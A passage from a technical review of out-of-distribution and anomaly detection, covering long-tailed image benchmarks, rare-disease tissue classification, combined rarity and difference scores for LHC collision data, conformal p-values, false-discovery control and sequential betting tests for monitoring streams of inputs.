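The linked method nearly closed the gap between common and rare classes on CIFAR10-LT, where its AUROC for detecting foreign images was 0.974. It needed pre-training to work, since adding the links to a network trained only on CIFAR10-LT and the outliers lowered the AUROC from 0.898 to 0.843. The pre-trained network had learned from a small-image version of ImageNet, which has many kinds of animal and vehicle, so the rare classes were probably already familiar to it. One of the six foreign test collections, Tiny ImageNet, is a subset of ImageNet, which may have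 made that test easier.

Progress on ImageNet-LT has been slower. The linked method had an AUROC of 0.748 there, and at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, it also accepted 82% of out-of-distribution ones.

### Rare diseases as the target

In some applications, the detector should flag rare classes. In *LoGex*, Müller and Hein (2024) studied microscope images of tissue, with four common classes of more than 1,000 training images each and twelve rare classes of ten each. They deliberately treated the rare classes as out-of-distribution because ten images are too few for reliable diagnosis. The system classifies the common cases and passes the rest on for special attention. Its anomaly score is the total probability it assigns to the twelve rare classes, so confusing one rare class with another does no harm.

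An ordinary classifier correctly identified 97% of cases of common diseases but only 44% of cases of rare ones, yet the total probability it assigned to the rare classes separated rare cases from common ones with an AUROC of 0.950. Retraining its final layer to give rare classes more weight raised accuracy on them to 68%, but lowered accuracy on common classes to 84% and the AUROC to 0.914.

LoGex instead creates more training images. Müller and Hein adapted a general image generator to the rare tissue samples and used a classifier to steer it towards the features of each rare class. Adding 100 generated images per class raised the AUROC to 0.963 without reducing accuracy on common classes. The images only had to differ from the common classes in ways that real rare cases do, and did not have to be realistic enough to teach an exact diagnosis.

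The detector could succeed without distinguishing a rare disease from an unknown one, because both need a specialist's attention. But the test included only the twelve rare classes that the classifier had already seen, so it does not show how well the detector would recognise a new disease.

### Rare cases within a common class

Long-tailed benchmarks define rarity by class label. To make trucks rare, researchers remove 99% of the truck photographs from the training set, then test the detector on ordinary trucks. But a rare input can also belong to a common class. Dietterich's exceptionally large stonefly is one example, and an aeroplane photographed from directly below could be another.

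Methods designed for rare classes may not help with these cases. PASCL leaves common classes out of its contrastive loss. Class-frequency correction could even increase false alarms, because it makes the detector less likely to accept any image that the classifier labels as an aeroplane.

Of the tests described here, the closest to this situation is Li and colleagues' comparison of ImageNet-OOD with normal photographs that show several objects. Those photographs are ambiguous but not necessarily rare. A direct test would need labels for unusual cases within each class, such as extreme sizes or viewpoints, and a measure of how often the detector flags them.

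## Scoring rarity and difference separately

A single anomaly score shows how unusual an input is but not in what way, so Caron, Hendriks and Verheyen (2021), in *Rare and Different*, computed two scores to look for signs of new particles in collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. They call an event, the record of one collision, "rare" if it belongs to a minority within the normal data and "different" if it has values that the normal data do not contain.

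Rarity and difference describe where an event lies relative to the normal data, regardless of what produced it. The normal data are simulated collisions that follow the Standard Model, the established theory of particles. A new particle could produce a kind of event that the Standard Model rarely produces. Such an event would count as rare even though the Standard Model doesn't include the particle.

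### Density for rarity

The rarity score comes from an autoregressive flow, a normalizing flow that models each feature of an event given the features before it. The event's density is the product of these conditional densities, and a low density gives a high score. The features include the number of particles of each type, the energy that seems to be missing, and the energies and directions of up to seven jets (sprays of particles) and four electrons or muons. Flows model categorical data poorly, so the team replaced each particle's type number with a random number within 0.5 of it.

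### Deep SVDD for difference

The difference score comes from Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which trains a neural network to send every normal input to the same target. The score is the squared distance by which an input misses it:

score(x) = ‖network(x) − target‖²

To keep its output constant, the network has to learn combinations of measurements that hardly vary across the normal data. Suppose two measurements are always equal in normal data and never exceed 10. A network that outputs 3 + x₁ − x₂ then matches a target of 3 for every normal input. The input (2, 5) gives an output of 0 and a score of 9. But (100, 100) gives an output of 3 and a score of 0, because its values are extreme but still equal. A density model should flag (100, 100) as anomalous.

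A single network may learn only a trivial regularity, such as the conservation of momentum, so Caron and colleagues trained 63 networks with different targets. Each target is a single number repeated to form a list. The 63 targets combine nine list lengths, from 5 to 233, with seven values, from 0 to 25.

A network can also hit its target by ignoring the input, and then every event scores 0. To prevent this, *One-Class Classification* (2021) lists the precautions recommended by the inventors of Deep SVDD, which are fixing the target in advance, leaving out the biases (constants normally added at each layer), and avoiding activation functions with a maximum value. Caron and colleagues kept the biases and even used 0 as a target, yet none of their networks learned to ignore the input.

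Even without a collapse, distance from the target is an imperfect measure of difference. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows a large empty space inside the sphere that Deep SVDD draws around normal data. Training pulls normal inputs towards the centre but does not spread them evenly, so an out-of-distribution input could land in the empty space and look normal. Rare normal inputs could also get high difference scores, because they contribute little to the average training error and the network may learn to place them poorly.

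### Four ways to combine the scores

The two scores have different scales, so Caron and colleagues converted each to its rank among the training events, from 0 to 1. They combined the 63 network scores into one difference score, then combined that with the rarity score. For both steps they used rules from an earlier paper, *Combining outlier analysis algorithms to identify new physics at the LHC* (van Beekveld, Caron and colleagues, 2020). The rules take the minimum (called AND), the maximum (OR), the product or the average of the scores.

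The table applies them to three invented events. The last row gives the threshold at which each rule flags 1% of normal events, assuming the two scores are independent for normal data.

| Event | Rarity | Difference | Minimum | Maximum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but not different | 0.998 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.998 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Different but not rare | 0.60 | 0.998 | 0.60 | 0.998 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
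| Fairly unusual on both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Threshold | | | 0.900 | 0.995 | 0.862 | 0.929 |

Only the maximum flags the first two events, but it misses the third, which the other rules catch. Every rule gives the first two events the same result because it treats the two scores alike, so the combined score doesn't show which kind of anomaly the detector found.

The best rule depends on the detectors and the signal. Van Beekveld and colleagues combined four detectors and tested them on simulated particles predicted by supersymmetry, a proposed extension of the Standard Model. With raw measurements as input, the maximum worked best for one type of particle, while a single detector beat all the combinations for the other. When three of the detectors used features learned by the fourth, a variational autoencoder, the minimum became the best rule. This fits the pattern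 in the table, where the minimum is high only if every detector scores a signal as at least fairly unusual, while the maximum is high if just one scores it as extreme.

### Results on open and secret data

*The Dark Machines Anomaly Score Challenge* (Aarrestad, van Beekveld and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 1,000 variants of 16 methods, including this one, on simulated collisions. The open part of the challenge had 34 test cases, each a hypothetical signal in one of four selections of events. A secret part contained signals that the developers did not know.

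The challenge measured how much a detector helps a signal stand out from the random variation in the number of normal events. If a threshold keeps a share ε_S of signal events and a share ε_B of normal events, the improvement is

ε_S / √ε_B

A threshold that keeps 20% of the signal and 0.01% of normal events gives 0.2/√0.0001 = 20. A value below 1 means the detector makes the signal harder to see. Each method was tested at three thresholds, which kept 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of normal events, and its best result was used, so the highest possible value was 100. The table shows the lowest, median and highest improvement across the signals.

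| Method | Open set: lowest | Open set: median | Open set: highest | Secret set: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow alone | 0.90 | 15.0 | 54 | 2 or less |
| Flow and Deep SVDD, minimum | 0.32 | 10.0 | 79 | 2.3 |
| Flow and Deep SVDD, average | 0.80 | 10.0 | 97 | 2.3 |
| Flow and Deep SVDD, product | 0.00 | 7.9 | 24 | 2 or less |
| Flow and Deep SVDD, maximum | 0.50 | 6.3 | 31 | 19.0 |

On the open set, the flow alone had the highest minimum and median results, and adding the difference score helped only with the easiest signals. On the secret set, Caron and colleagues report that the combined method beat the flow on all three measures, though no single rule for combining the scores was best on all of them. Taking the maximum gave the highest median and peak, and taking the average gave the best result on the hardest signal.

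They attribute the reversal to flows, which tend to overestimate density where training data are sparse. A flow may therefore not score an extremely anomalous event as rare enough, whereas Deep SVDD should still place it far from the target. They also suspect that the secret set contains more events that are different. This is plausible, but nobody could check it while the signals remained secret, and Aarrestad and colleagues call the cause of the flow's decline unclear.

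The results on the secret set support the maximum rule more than the general idea of combining scores. The medians for the minimum and the average fell from 10 on the open set to 2.3 on the secret one, and a physicist choosing a rule by its open-set median would have picked one of those two. But the maximum rule does not explain the success by itself. When a variational autoencoder replaced the 63 networks, the same rule again had a median of 6.3 on the open set but reached no more than 2 on the secret one. The method is also ambiguous, because the normalisation formula that Aarrestad and colleagues print gives anomalous events low values. Taken literally, it would swap the roles of the minimum and the maximum, so the comparison assumes that the code reversed it.

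Caron and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.122 between the rarity and difference scores, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 between typical pairs of Deep SVDD networks. The two scores therefore carry largely separate information. But random error in either score would also lower the correlation, so the figure does not show that one measures rarity and the other difference. The challenge did not test this, because a method earned the same credit for a signal event whichever score revealed it, and no event was labelled "rare" or "different".

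### Combining tests through p-values

*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) combines the typicality test with Rao's score test, which measures how strongly new data would push the model's parameters to change.

In the 1,000-dimensional bell curve, each test can catch an anomaly that the other misses. If only the centre of the curve is adjustable, Rao's statistic for a batch is the squared length of the sum of its inputs. A single input at the centre has a statistic of 0, which looks perfectly normal, but the typicality test flags it. Two identical inputs on the shell pass the typicality test, but their Rao statistic is about 4,000, compared with about 2,000 for two independent draws.

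To combine the tests, Bergamin and colleagues convert each result to a p-value, the share of held-out normal data with a result at least as extreme. They then use a method that Ronald Fisher published in 1925:

X² = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂)

If the tests are independent, X² follows the chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom for normal data. The rare event in the first table has p-values of 0.002 and 0.40, which combine to 0.0065. The event that is fairly unusual on both scores has two p-values of 0.05, which combine to 0.017. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fisher's method and the maximum rule both flag the first event but not the second. The physicists' product rule flags the second but not the first, because it multiplies ranks near 1, where an extreme value hardly changes the product.

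Fisher's method makes the strong assumption that the two p-values are independent. If someone ran the same test twice and got 0.04 both times, the method would give a combined p-value of 0.012, although the second run added no evidence. For single inputs in the bell-curve example, the two statistics are far from independent because both depend only on distance from the centre. Ranking an input's X² against the X² values of held-out normal inputs would restore the intended false-positive rate.

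Other detectors model the usual values of several statistics. DoSE, a 2021 method that Bergamin and colleagues describe, estimates a density for each statistic from the training data and adds the log densities, so it can use statistics for which both high and low values are suspicious. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) measures the size of the gradient an input produces in each layer of a network and models these sizes jointly. This method beat the typicality test for most combinations of model and image dataset.

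### Density and dimension

A second statistic is especially useful if it explains the errors of the first. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) pairs density with local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an input can vary while remaining likely under the model. For example, this dimension is 2 for points on a thin sheet and 1 for points on a thin thread.

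Suppose a model puts 99% of its probability on a sheet one unit wide and 0.001 thick, and 1% on a thread of the same length and thickness. The thread has a thousandth of the sheet's volume, so its density is about ten times higher, even though the model rarely generates samples there. Zhang and colleagues argued that smooth images occupy regions like the thread, and Kamkari and colleagues argue the same for simple out-of-distribution images, such as house numbers. Their detector accepts an input only if its density and dimension are both high enough.

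With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, adding dimension to density raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 for house numbers, but only from 0.391 to 0.655 for celebrity faces. These figures are somewhat biased in the method's favour because they use the best pair of thresholds at each false-positive rate, and finding that pair requires foreign examples. The AUROC also cannot be lower than for density alone, since the dimension threshold can be set so low that it has no effect.

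### Naming the kind of shift

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* keeps a long list of statistics and uses it to identify the kind of foreign input. Its method, DISC, adds different amounts of noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. At each noise level, it compares the noisy and restored images in several ways, including pixel error, visual structure, texture and frequency content. The paper also extends Zhang and colleagues' theorem to show that a single statistic cannot tell every pair of foreign sources apart.

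The tests used five foreign sets for each normal dataset. For CIFAR-10, these included flipped photographs, photographs with a black patch, butterflies and handwritten digits. The table shows how well each method separated foreign from normal images and how often a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, identified the correct set.

| Method | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: correct set | ImageNet: AUROC | ImageNet: correct set |
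|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 50% | 0.640 | 19% |
| Diffusion model, pixel error only | 0.753 | 38% | Not compared here | 39% |
| Ten existing scores, kept separate | Not applicable | 71% | Not applicable | 34% |
| DISC | 0.826 | 71% | 0.740 | 62% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the benefit came from keeping the scores separate, since ten existing scores did as well as DISC at identifying which set an image came from. DISC's own statistics made a large difference only on ImageNet. DISC also takes more compute than an ordinary detector because it needs many passes through the diffusion model for each image.

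The classifier had labelled examples of every foreign set, so its accuracy does not show that it could recognise a new kind of shift. DISC can help an operator tell a damaged photograph from a new species. The tests had no category for rare but normal images, however, so they do not show that DISC can tell a new species from an unusual specimen of a known one.

### What a two-score plot can diagnose

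An operator could plot rarity against difference instead of combining them. An input with high rarity and low difference has extreme values but keeps the usual relationships between measurements, so a tail event is a reasonable first guess. An input with low rarity and high difference suggests that the density model has missed a broken relationship. In similar plots of density against dimension, Kamkari and colleagues found that normal and out-of-distribution images formed clearly separate groups, even where the groups overlapped on each score alone.

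As with a single score, the probability that an input is foreign depends on how many normal and foreign inputs land in its part of the plot. Suppose that one input in a thousand is foreign and that the two scores are independent for normal inputs. Suppose also that 20% of foreign inputs rank above 0.99 on both scores, and another 20% rank above 0.99 on rarity but below 0.90 on difference. Among a million inputs, the region with high rarity but lower difference then holds about 9,000 normal inputs and 200 foreign ones, so an input there is only 2% likely to be foreign. The region where both scores are high holds about 100 normal inputs and 200 foreign ones, so an input there is 67% likely to be foreign.

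That large gap depends on the two scores being independent in the tail. If one in ten of the rarest normal inputs also had a top difference score, because the networks had learned too little about such inputs, the region would hold about 1,000 normal inputs and the probability would fall to 17%. An overall correlation of 0.122 does not show which case applies. An operator could check by scoring held-out inputs that experts have confirmed as rare but normal and counting how many also score high on difference.

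Both scores fail when foreign inputs resemble common normal ones. In the Dark Machines challenge, most detectors performed close to chance on hypothetical particles called charginos and neutralinos when the two had similar masses, because their events have little energy and do not lie in the tails. Van Beekveld and colleagues warn that their methods cannot find new physics that only adds more ordinary events. Using more statistics does not always help. DISC had an AUROC of 0.507 on mirror images of ImageNet photographs, although a mirror image rarely needs a different label.

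Normal inputs can also score high on both, for example if they come from a rare mechanism that the training sample missed. Ordinary collisions could do the same if the simulation describes them badly, since simulated collisions define what is normal for both scores. Caron and colleagues expect physicists to control this problem with the checks they already use in other searches, such as varying the simulation and comparing it with data in which they expect no signal.

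## Judging alarms over a stream of inputs

A single high score is not enough to tell whether an input is rare but normal or out-of-distribution, but an operator can use a long stream of inputs to check whether high scores have become too common. If nothing has changed, high scores should occur at a predictable rate. A threshold that flags 0.1% of normal inputs should raise about 1,000 alarms on a day with a million normal inputs. An increase to 1,200 may or may not signal a change, depending on how much the count varies by chance and how accurately the operator has estimated the 0.1% rate.

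### Are 1,200 alarms too many?

If the inputs are independent and the rate is exactly 0.1%, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 32, so 1,200 is more than six standard deviations above the expected count. In practice, the operator has to set the threshold from a calibration set, a finite sample of normal inputs kept out of training. With 999 calibration inputs, the 0.1% threshold is their highest score, which varies a lot from sample to sample.

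*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses a known result to describe this variation. If the threshold is the ℓ-th highest of n calibration scores, the true false-positive rate follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ. Its mean is ℓ/(n + 1), and for small rates its standard deviation is about the mean divided by √ℓ. With 999 calibration inputs, ℓ is 1, so the standard deviation is about as large as the mean. About 90% of such thresholds would produce between 50 and 3,000 alarms on an average normal day, and 30% would produce at least 1,200.

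| Calibration inputs | Standard deviation from calibration | Standard deviation including daily variation | How far 1,200 is above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1,000 alarms | 1,000 alarms | 0.2 standard deviations |
| 9,999 | 316 | 318 | 0.6 |
| 99,999 | 100 | 105 | 1.9 |
| 999,999 | 32 | 45 | 4.5 |

An operator with 999 calibration inputs can conclude almost nothing from 1,200 alarms, whereas with about a million, an excess this large would arise by chance only about once in 100,000 comparisons. An operator with a small calibration set can instead compare the count with those of earlier days, because they all used the same threshold. That comparison can reveal a change, but not whether the earlier days already included foreign inputs.

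Even a clear excess of alarms doesn't show what changed. The 200 extra alarms could come from 200 foreign inputs that all cross the threshold, or from 1,000 foreign inputs if one in five crosses it. They could also come from normal inputs alone. If normal scores follow a bell curve, raising the mean by just 0.055 standard deviations increases the expected count from 1,000 to 1,200. Balachandran described this ambiguity with two identical streams.

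Labeling a sample of alarms can help show whether the extra alarms come from foreign inputs or from drift in the normal data. If all the extra alarms are foreign, they make up one alarm in six, and the other five are still tail events. An expert who examined 30 randomly chosen alarms would then have only a 0.4% chance of finding no foreign input, so finding none would point to drift.

### Conformal p-values

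An alarm count records only whether each score passed one threshold. A conformal p-value keeps more information by ranking a new score among the calibration scores:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

For example, if four of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A new normal input is equally likely to take any rank, so it has a 0.5% chance of a p-value this low. The same argument gave the 1/(n + 1) chance that a new value exceeds every training example. The argument holds for any continuous score and any distribution if the calibration inputs and new normal inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

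With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.001 when n is 999. A score just above the calibration maximum and one a thousand times higher both get this p-value, so telling them apart requires an extreme value model of the tail.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. Bates and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee that applies to most individual sets. The nominal share of normal inputs that score above the i-th highest calibration score is i/(n + 1). They compute upper limits b₁, b₂ and so on that cover the true shares at every rank at once, with a chosen probability such as 90%, and report bᵢ instead of i/(n + 1).

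One version of the correction can be set to make the p-values valid for at least 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs, this setting raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046 and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038, so the detector will miss more outliers.

### Controlling the share of false alarms

Operators often care less about the share of normal inputs that a detector flags than about the share of its alarms that are false. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged inputs that are normal. The standard way to limit it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works as follows for m inputs and a limit α:

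- Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
- Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m.
- Flag the inputs with the k smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

Suppose ten inputs have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.032, 0.038 and six values above 0.2, and the overall limit is 10%. The limits for the four smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The fourth p-value is within its limit, so the procedure flags all four inputs, even though the third is slightly above its own limit.

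The minimum p-value severely restricts this procedure on a large stream. With a million inputs, 999 calibration inputs and a limit of 10%, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which qualifies only if k is at least 10,000. The procedure must therefore flag at least 10,000 inputs or none. With 999,999 calibration inputs, the minimum k falls to ten. However high a lone foreign input scores, the procedure can flag it only if enough other inputs also have very low p-values.

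Using the same calibration set for every input also makes the p-values dependent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, all the p-values tend to be too small. Bates and colleagues show that with n calibration scores, the correlation between the p-values of any two normal inputs is only 1/(n + 2), but these small correlations add up when a test combines many p-values.

Fisher's method is one such test. When it combines p-values from three times as many new inputs as there are calibration inputs, the average false-alarm rate is 20.5% rather than the nominal 5%, and for the worst 10% of calibration sets the rate exceeds 71.7%. Bates and colleagues correct the average rate by shrinking the amount by which Fisher's statistic exceeds its expected value. At this ratio of new to calibration inputs, the correction halves that excess.

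The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs no such correction to control the false discovery rate on average, because the dependence is positive. The rate can still exceed the limit for an operator with an unlucky calibration set. Bates and colleagues tested this with an isolation forest, a detector that scores points by how easily random splits separate them from the rest. They set a limit of 20% and made 10% of the test inputs outliers. The table shows four of their seven datasets. The middle column gives the false discovery rate that a tenth of the simulated operators exceeded.

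| Data | False discovery rate exceeded by a tenth of operators, plain / corrected p-values | Outliers caught on average, plain / corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card transactions | 22.8% / 20.2% | 68% / 61% |
| Mammography | 28.6% / 17.0% | 18% / 6% |
| Shuttle | 22.8% / 19.8% | 98% / 98% |
| ALOI | 4.8% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The correction kept the rate at or very near the limit for about 90% of operators. It caused few additional missed outliers when the scores separated outliers well, but many when they did not. On ALOI, the detector caught practically no outliers with either kind of p-value, so a guarantee about false alarms does not make a weak score useful.

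### Guaranteeing the detection of unknown categories

Limiting false alarms does not limit how many foreign inputs go undetected. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, provide a guarantee for undetected inputs too. Their method uses a clean set of examples from known categories, an unlabelled sample of the stream and an upper limit on the share of inputs from unknown categories. A biologist who sorts freshwater insects, for example, may know from experience that at most 10% of specimens belong to species missing from the training data.

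At any threshold, let F₀ be the share of known inputs that score below it, Fₘ the share of the whole stream, and Fₐ the share of unknown inputs. If a share α of the stream is unknown, then

Fₐ = [Fₘ − (1 − α) F₀] / α

Suppose α is 10%, and 96% of the clean set and 86.9% of the stream score below some threshold. Then Fₐ is (0.869 − 0.9 × 0.96)/0.1, or 5%, so the threshold catches 95% of unknown inputs and wrongly flags 4% of known ones. We can calculate both rates without labelling any unknown inputs.

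The method divides by α, so small errors in the two measured shares become large errors in Fₐ when unknown inputs are rare. The theorem shows that about 315,000 inputs in each dataset are enough when α is 10%, and about 35 million when α is 1%, to guarantee with 95% confidence that a threshold aimed at catching 95% of unknown inputs catches at least 90%. Smaller datasets may also be enough.

If the operator overestimates α, the detector raises more false alarms, but the guarantee still holds as long as unknown inputs tend to score at least as high as known ones. The detector's quality affects only the number of false alarms, so even a useless score would meet the target, by flagging nearly everything.

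The guarantee holds only if the distribution of known inputs stays the same, which rules out one of Balachandran's two situations. Future unknown inputs must also come from the same distribution as those already in the stream. The share of unknown inputs may change, but the guarantee no longer applies if a new kind of insect with lower scores appears.

### Tests that can stop at any time

Repeating an ordinary test creates another source of false alarms. A test run daily, with a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each time, has a 31% chance of raising at least one in a year. Sequential tests avoid this by accumulating evidence like winnings in a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by a payoff after every input. The payoff must average at most 1 if nothing has changed. In that case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by a 1939 theorem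 of Jean Ville. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the operator can raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20, however long the stream.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) constructs such bets from conformal p-values. One version of its example multiplies the stake by 2(1 − p), so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.8 and a p-value of 0.9 cuts it to a fifth. Six p-values of 0.1 in a row raise the stake from 1 to 34, which is enough for an alarm.

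This bet suits a change that lowers most p-values. It would miss the day with 1,200 alarms, because the losses on ordinary inputs would far outweigh the gains from 200 extra low p-values. A better bet for that case multiplies the stake by 1.2 when p is at most 0.001 and by 0.9998 otherwise. Over a day with 1,200 alarms, the stake grows by a factor of about 150 million. Over a normal day with 1,000, it shrinks by a factor of about 50 million, so a normal day followed by a day with 1,200 leaves only about 3 times the initial stake. The operator can avoid this by dividing the initial stake into 365 parts and starting a new bet with one part each day. The combined bet is still fair because each separate bet is fair.

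The test in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* adds each new input to the reference data, which makes successive p-values independent. But out-of-distribution inputs also join the reference data, so later inputs of the same kind gradually stop looking unusual. With a fixed calibration set, the p-values are dependent and the operator doesn't know the exact alarm rate, so this case needs a different test.

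*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) handles this kind of uncertainty by requiring a bet to be fair for every probability in a range. In one example, a model predicts that an agent's move to the right succeeds 65–85% of the time, but wind has raised the true rate to 95%. A bet pays 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a failure. At 85%, its average payoff is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, and it is lower at the other rates in the range. At 95%, the average is 1.065, and the stake typically takes about 67 moves to reach 20.

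The same method works for alarm counts. An operator who knows from calibration data that the normal alarm rate is at most 0.11% could use a bet that multiplies the stake by 12/11 after each alarm and by 0.9999 after each input without one. A day with 1,200 alarms then multiplies the stake by about 83, which is enough to signal a change at the 5% limit but not at the 1% limit. With only 999 calibration inputs, the normal rate could easily be above 0.12%, so 1,200 alarms would not be evidence of a change under any fair bet.

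Kurečka and colleagues also proved that, for the class of models they study, any monitor with a guaranteed limit on false alarms can be matched by a betting monitor that has the same limit and raises its alarm at least as early on every run. In 925 tests across 23 environments, their betting monitor detected errors in the model faster than earlier monitors did and missed fewer of them when it could use additional features. These tests checked predictions of how an environment responds to actions, so they are only indirect evidence about streams of anomaly scores.

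Other tests compare a whole batch with the model. Examples are the typicality test and the test that Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) propose in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

### Correlated inputs, slow drift and single cases

The calculations for 1,200 alarms assume independent inputs, but neighbouring video frames and repeated requests from one customer are often similar. If each unusual scene produces 20 nearly identical frames, 1,000 alarms come from only 50 independent events, and the standard deviation of the daily count rises from 32 to 141. With a million calibration inputs clustered in the same way, 1,200 is one standard deviation above the expected 1,000. The operator could count scenes instead of frames, or estimate the variation from earlier days' counts.

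Slow drift causes a different problem. Sequential tests can detect it, but they may raise an alarm about a change of season that needs no response. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes a threshold that adjusts itself. It rises after each alarm and falls slightly after each input without one:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (1 if there was an alarm, otherwise 0, minus α)

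Here η controls the size of each step. If the scores are bounded, the long-run share of alarms approaches α for any sequence of inputs. The daily count will therefore stay near its target even if out-of-distribution inputs become common, so operators can't rely on it to detect the change. They should also track the threshold, because a steady rise shows that scores are increasing.

Evidence from a stream is most useful when a problem lasts. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) built a small hardware monitor for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The monitor flags an image if any of eight measurements of the input, the network's activity or its output is outside the usual range for the predicted class. It raises an alarm when at least two of the last three images were flagged. If it flags each image independently with probability p, the chance that a given three consecutive images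 meet this condition is 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The monitor flagged 1.03% of normal images and 13.6% of house numbers. At these rates, the formula gives alarm chances of 0.03% and 5%, a ratio of about 160. A camera that keeps sending house numbers would therefore soon trigger an alarm, even though most of the images pass individually. But the formula assumes that the images are independent, and one difficult scene lasting three frames could trigger an alarm.

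A single foreign input, such as one malicious prompt among a million ordinary ones, leaves no such pattern, because it adds at most one alarm to a count that varies by dozens. To catch it, the operator needs a score that separates it from normal inputs, a plausible description of what foreign inputs look like, or a person who checks the alarms.

### What to do about an alarm

An operator usually has to decide what to do with the system's output before anyone knows where the input came from. Once an expert has found the cause, the operator can decide what to do with the data.

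| Finding | What to do with the output | What to do with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Tail event that the model handles well | Use it | Keep the input in the reference data |
| Tail event that the model handles badly | Abstain, or escalate to a person | Keep it, collect similar cases and retrain |
| Isolated foreign input, such as a sensor fault | Abstain, and repair the source | Store it separately with its cause |
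| New kind of input that keeps arriving | Escalate until the model can handle it | Collect labelled examples and retrain if the system should cover it; otherwise, filter it out earlier |
| Cause still unknown | Decide by the costs of each error | Hold it for review and leave it out of the reference data for now |

After retraining, the operator needs to set the threshold again, because the new model may give the same inputs different scores.

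While the cause is unknown, the right response depends on how likely the input is to be foreign and how much harm each kind of error would do. In the earlier bell-curve example, an input at +3 was 5.2% likely to be foreign. Intervening there is worthwhile on average only if missing a foreign input does more than about 18 times as much harm as an unnecessary intervention. Asking a person to look at a photograph may therefore be justified when stopping a production line is not.

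In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured whether acting on alarms helps robots in simulation. They saved the state of each run at many points and restarted from those points 128,340 times, either letting the robot continue or first making it follow a scripted recovery. Of 66 failed runs in one test, only 14 had a point from which continuing had an estimated chance of success of at least 50%. With the scripted recovery as another option, the number rose to 34. An alarm is therefore more useful when the operator has a better response.

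They also calculated when it pays to stop a run and start again. In simplified form,

break-even false-alarm rate = odds of failure × share of failures caught × cost saved per caught failure / cost of a false alarm

Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately would save time overall only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0–3.3% of successful runs. One real monitor, tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate, increased the time per completed task compared with never intervening. The limit is so low partly because the calculation counts only the time saved by stopping a failed run early. If a failure could injure someone, catching it would matter far more, and a much higher false-alarm rate would be acceptable.

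### Judging monitors by the model's errors

Sateesan and Dushku's experiments also show that an alarm can be wrong about an input's origin but right about the risk. For comparison, they applied the Mahalanobis distance to the same eight measurements, which detected only 4.9% of house numbers at a 1% false-positive rate. Adding 224 measurements of the network's internal activity raised this to 5.4%. One of the original eight, the entropy of the classifier's output, had a respectable AUROC of 0.836 but detected only 2.8% of house numbers at the same false-positive rate.

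They attribute the poor results to hard normal images. The classifier is unsure about some CIFAR-10 photographs, and the measurements for these overlap with those for house numbers. A benchmark based on origin counts an alarm on such a photograph as an error by the monitor, even when the classifier has mislabelled the photograph and the operator needs the alarm.

In another test, they flipped random bits in the classifier's stored weights, and their own monitor responded to the harm this caused. Eight of the 18 damaged versions with ordinary 32-bit weights kept their accuracy, and the monitor flagged 1.0–1.1% of their inputs, about the normal rate. The other ten lost 50 to 74 percentage points of accuracy, and the monitor flagged between 66.5% and 100% of their inputs. The 18 versions came from only three random sequences of flips, but the separation between the two groups is very clear.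 If the test had required the monitor to detect any change to the weights, the eight harmless cases would have counted as failures.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three things a monitor can check: whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for, whether an input resembles the training data, and whether the input is "out of model scope", meaning the model can't be relied on to handle it. They take the idea of model scope from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, which argues that an input's foreign origin is only a rough guide to errors, because models handle some foreign inputs correctly and get some normal ones wrong.

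The difference can be large when foreign inputs are rare. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are foreign, and is wrong on all the foreign inputs and 2% of the normal ones. It makes 20,980 errors. A perfect detector of foreign inputs would catch fewer than 5% of them, while a monitor that caught half the errors on normal inputs would catch about ten times as many. The model's errors are therefore a better measure than foreign inputs for deciding whether to trust an output.

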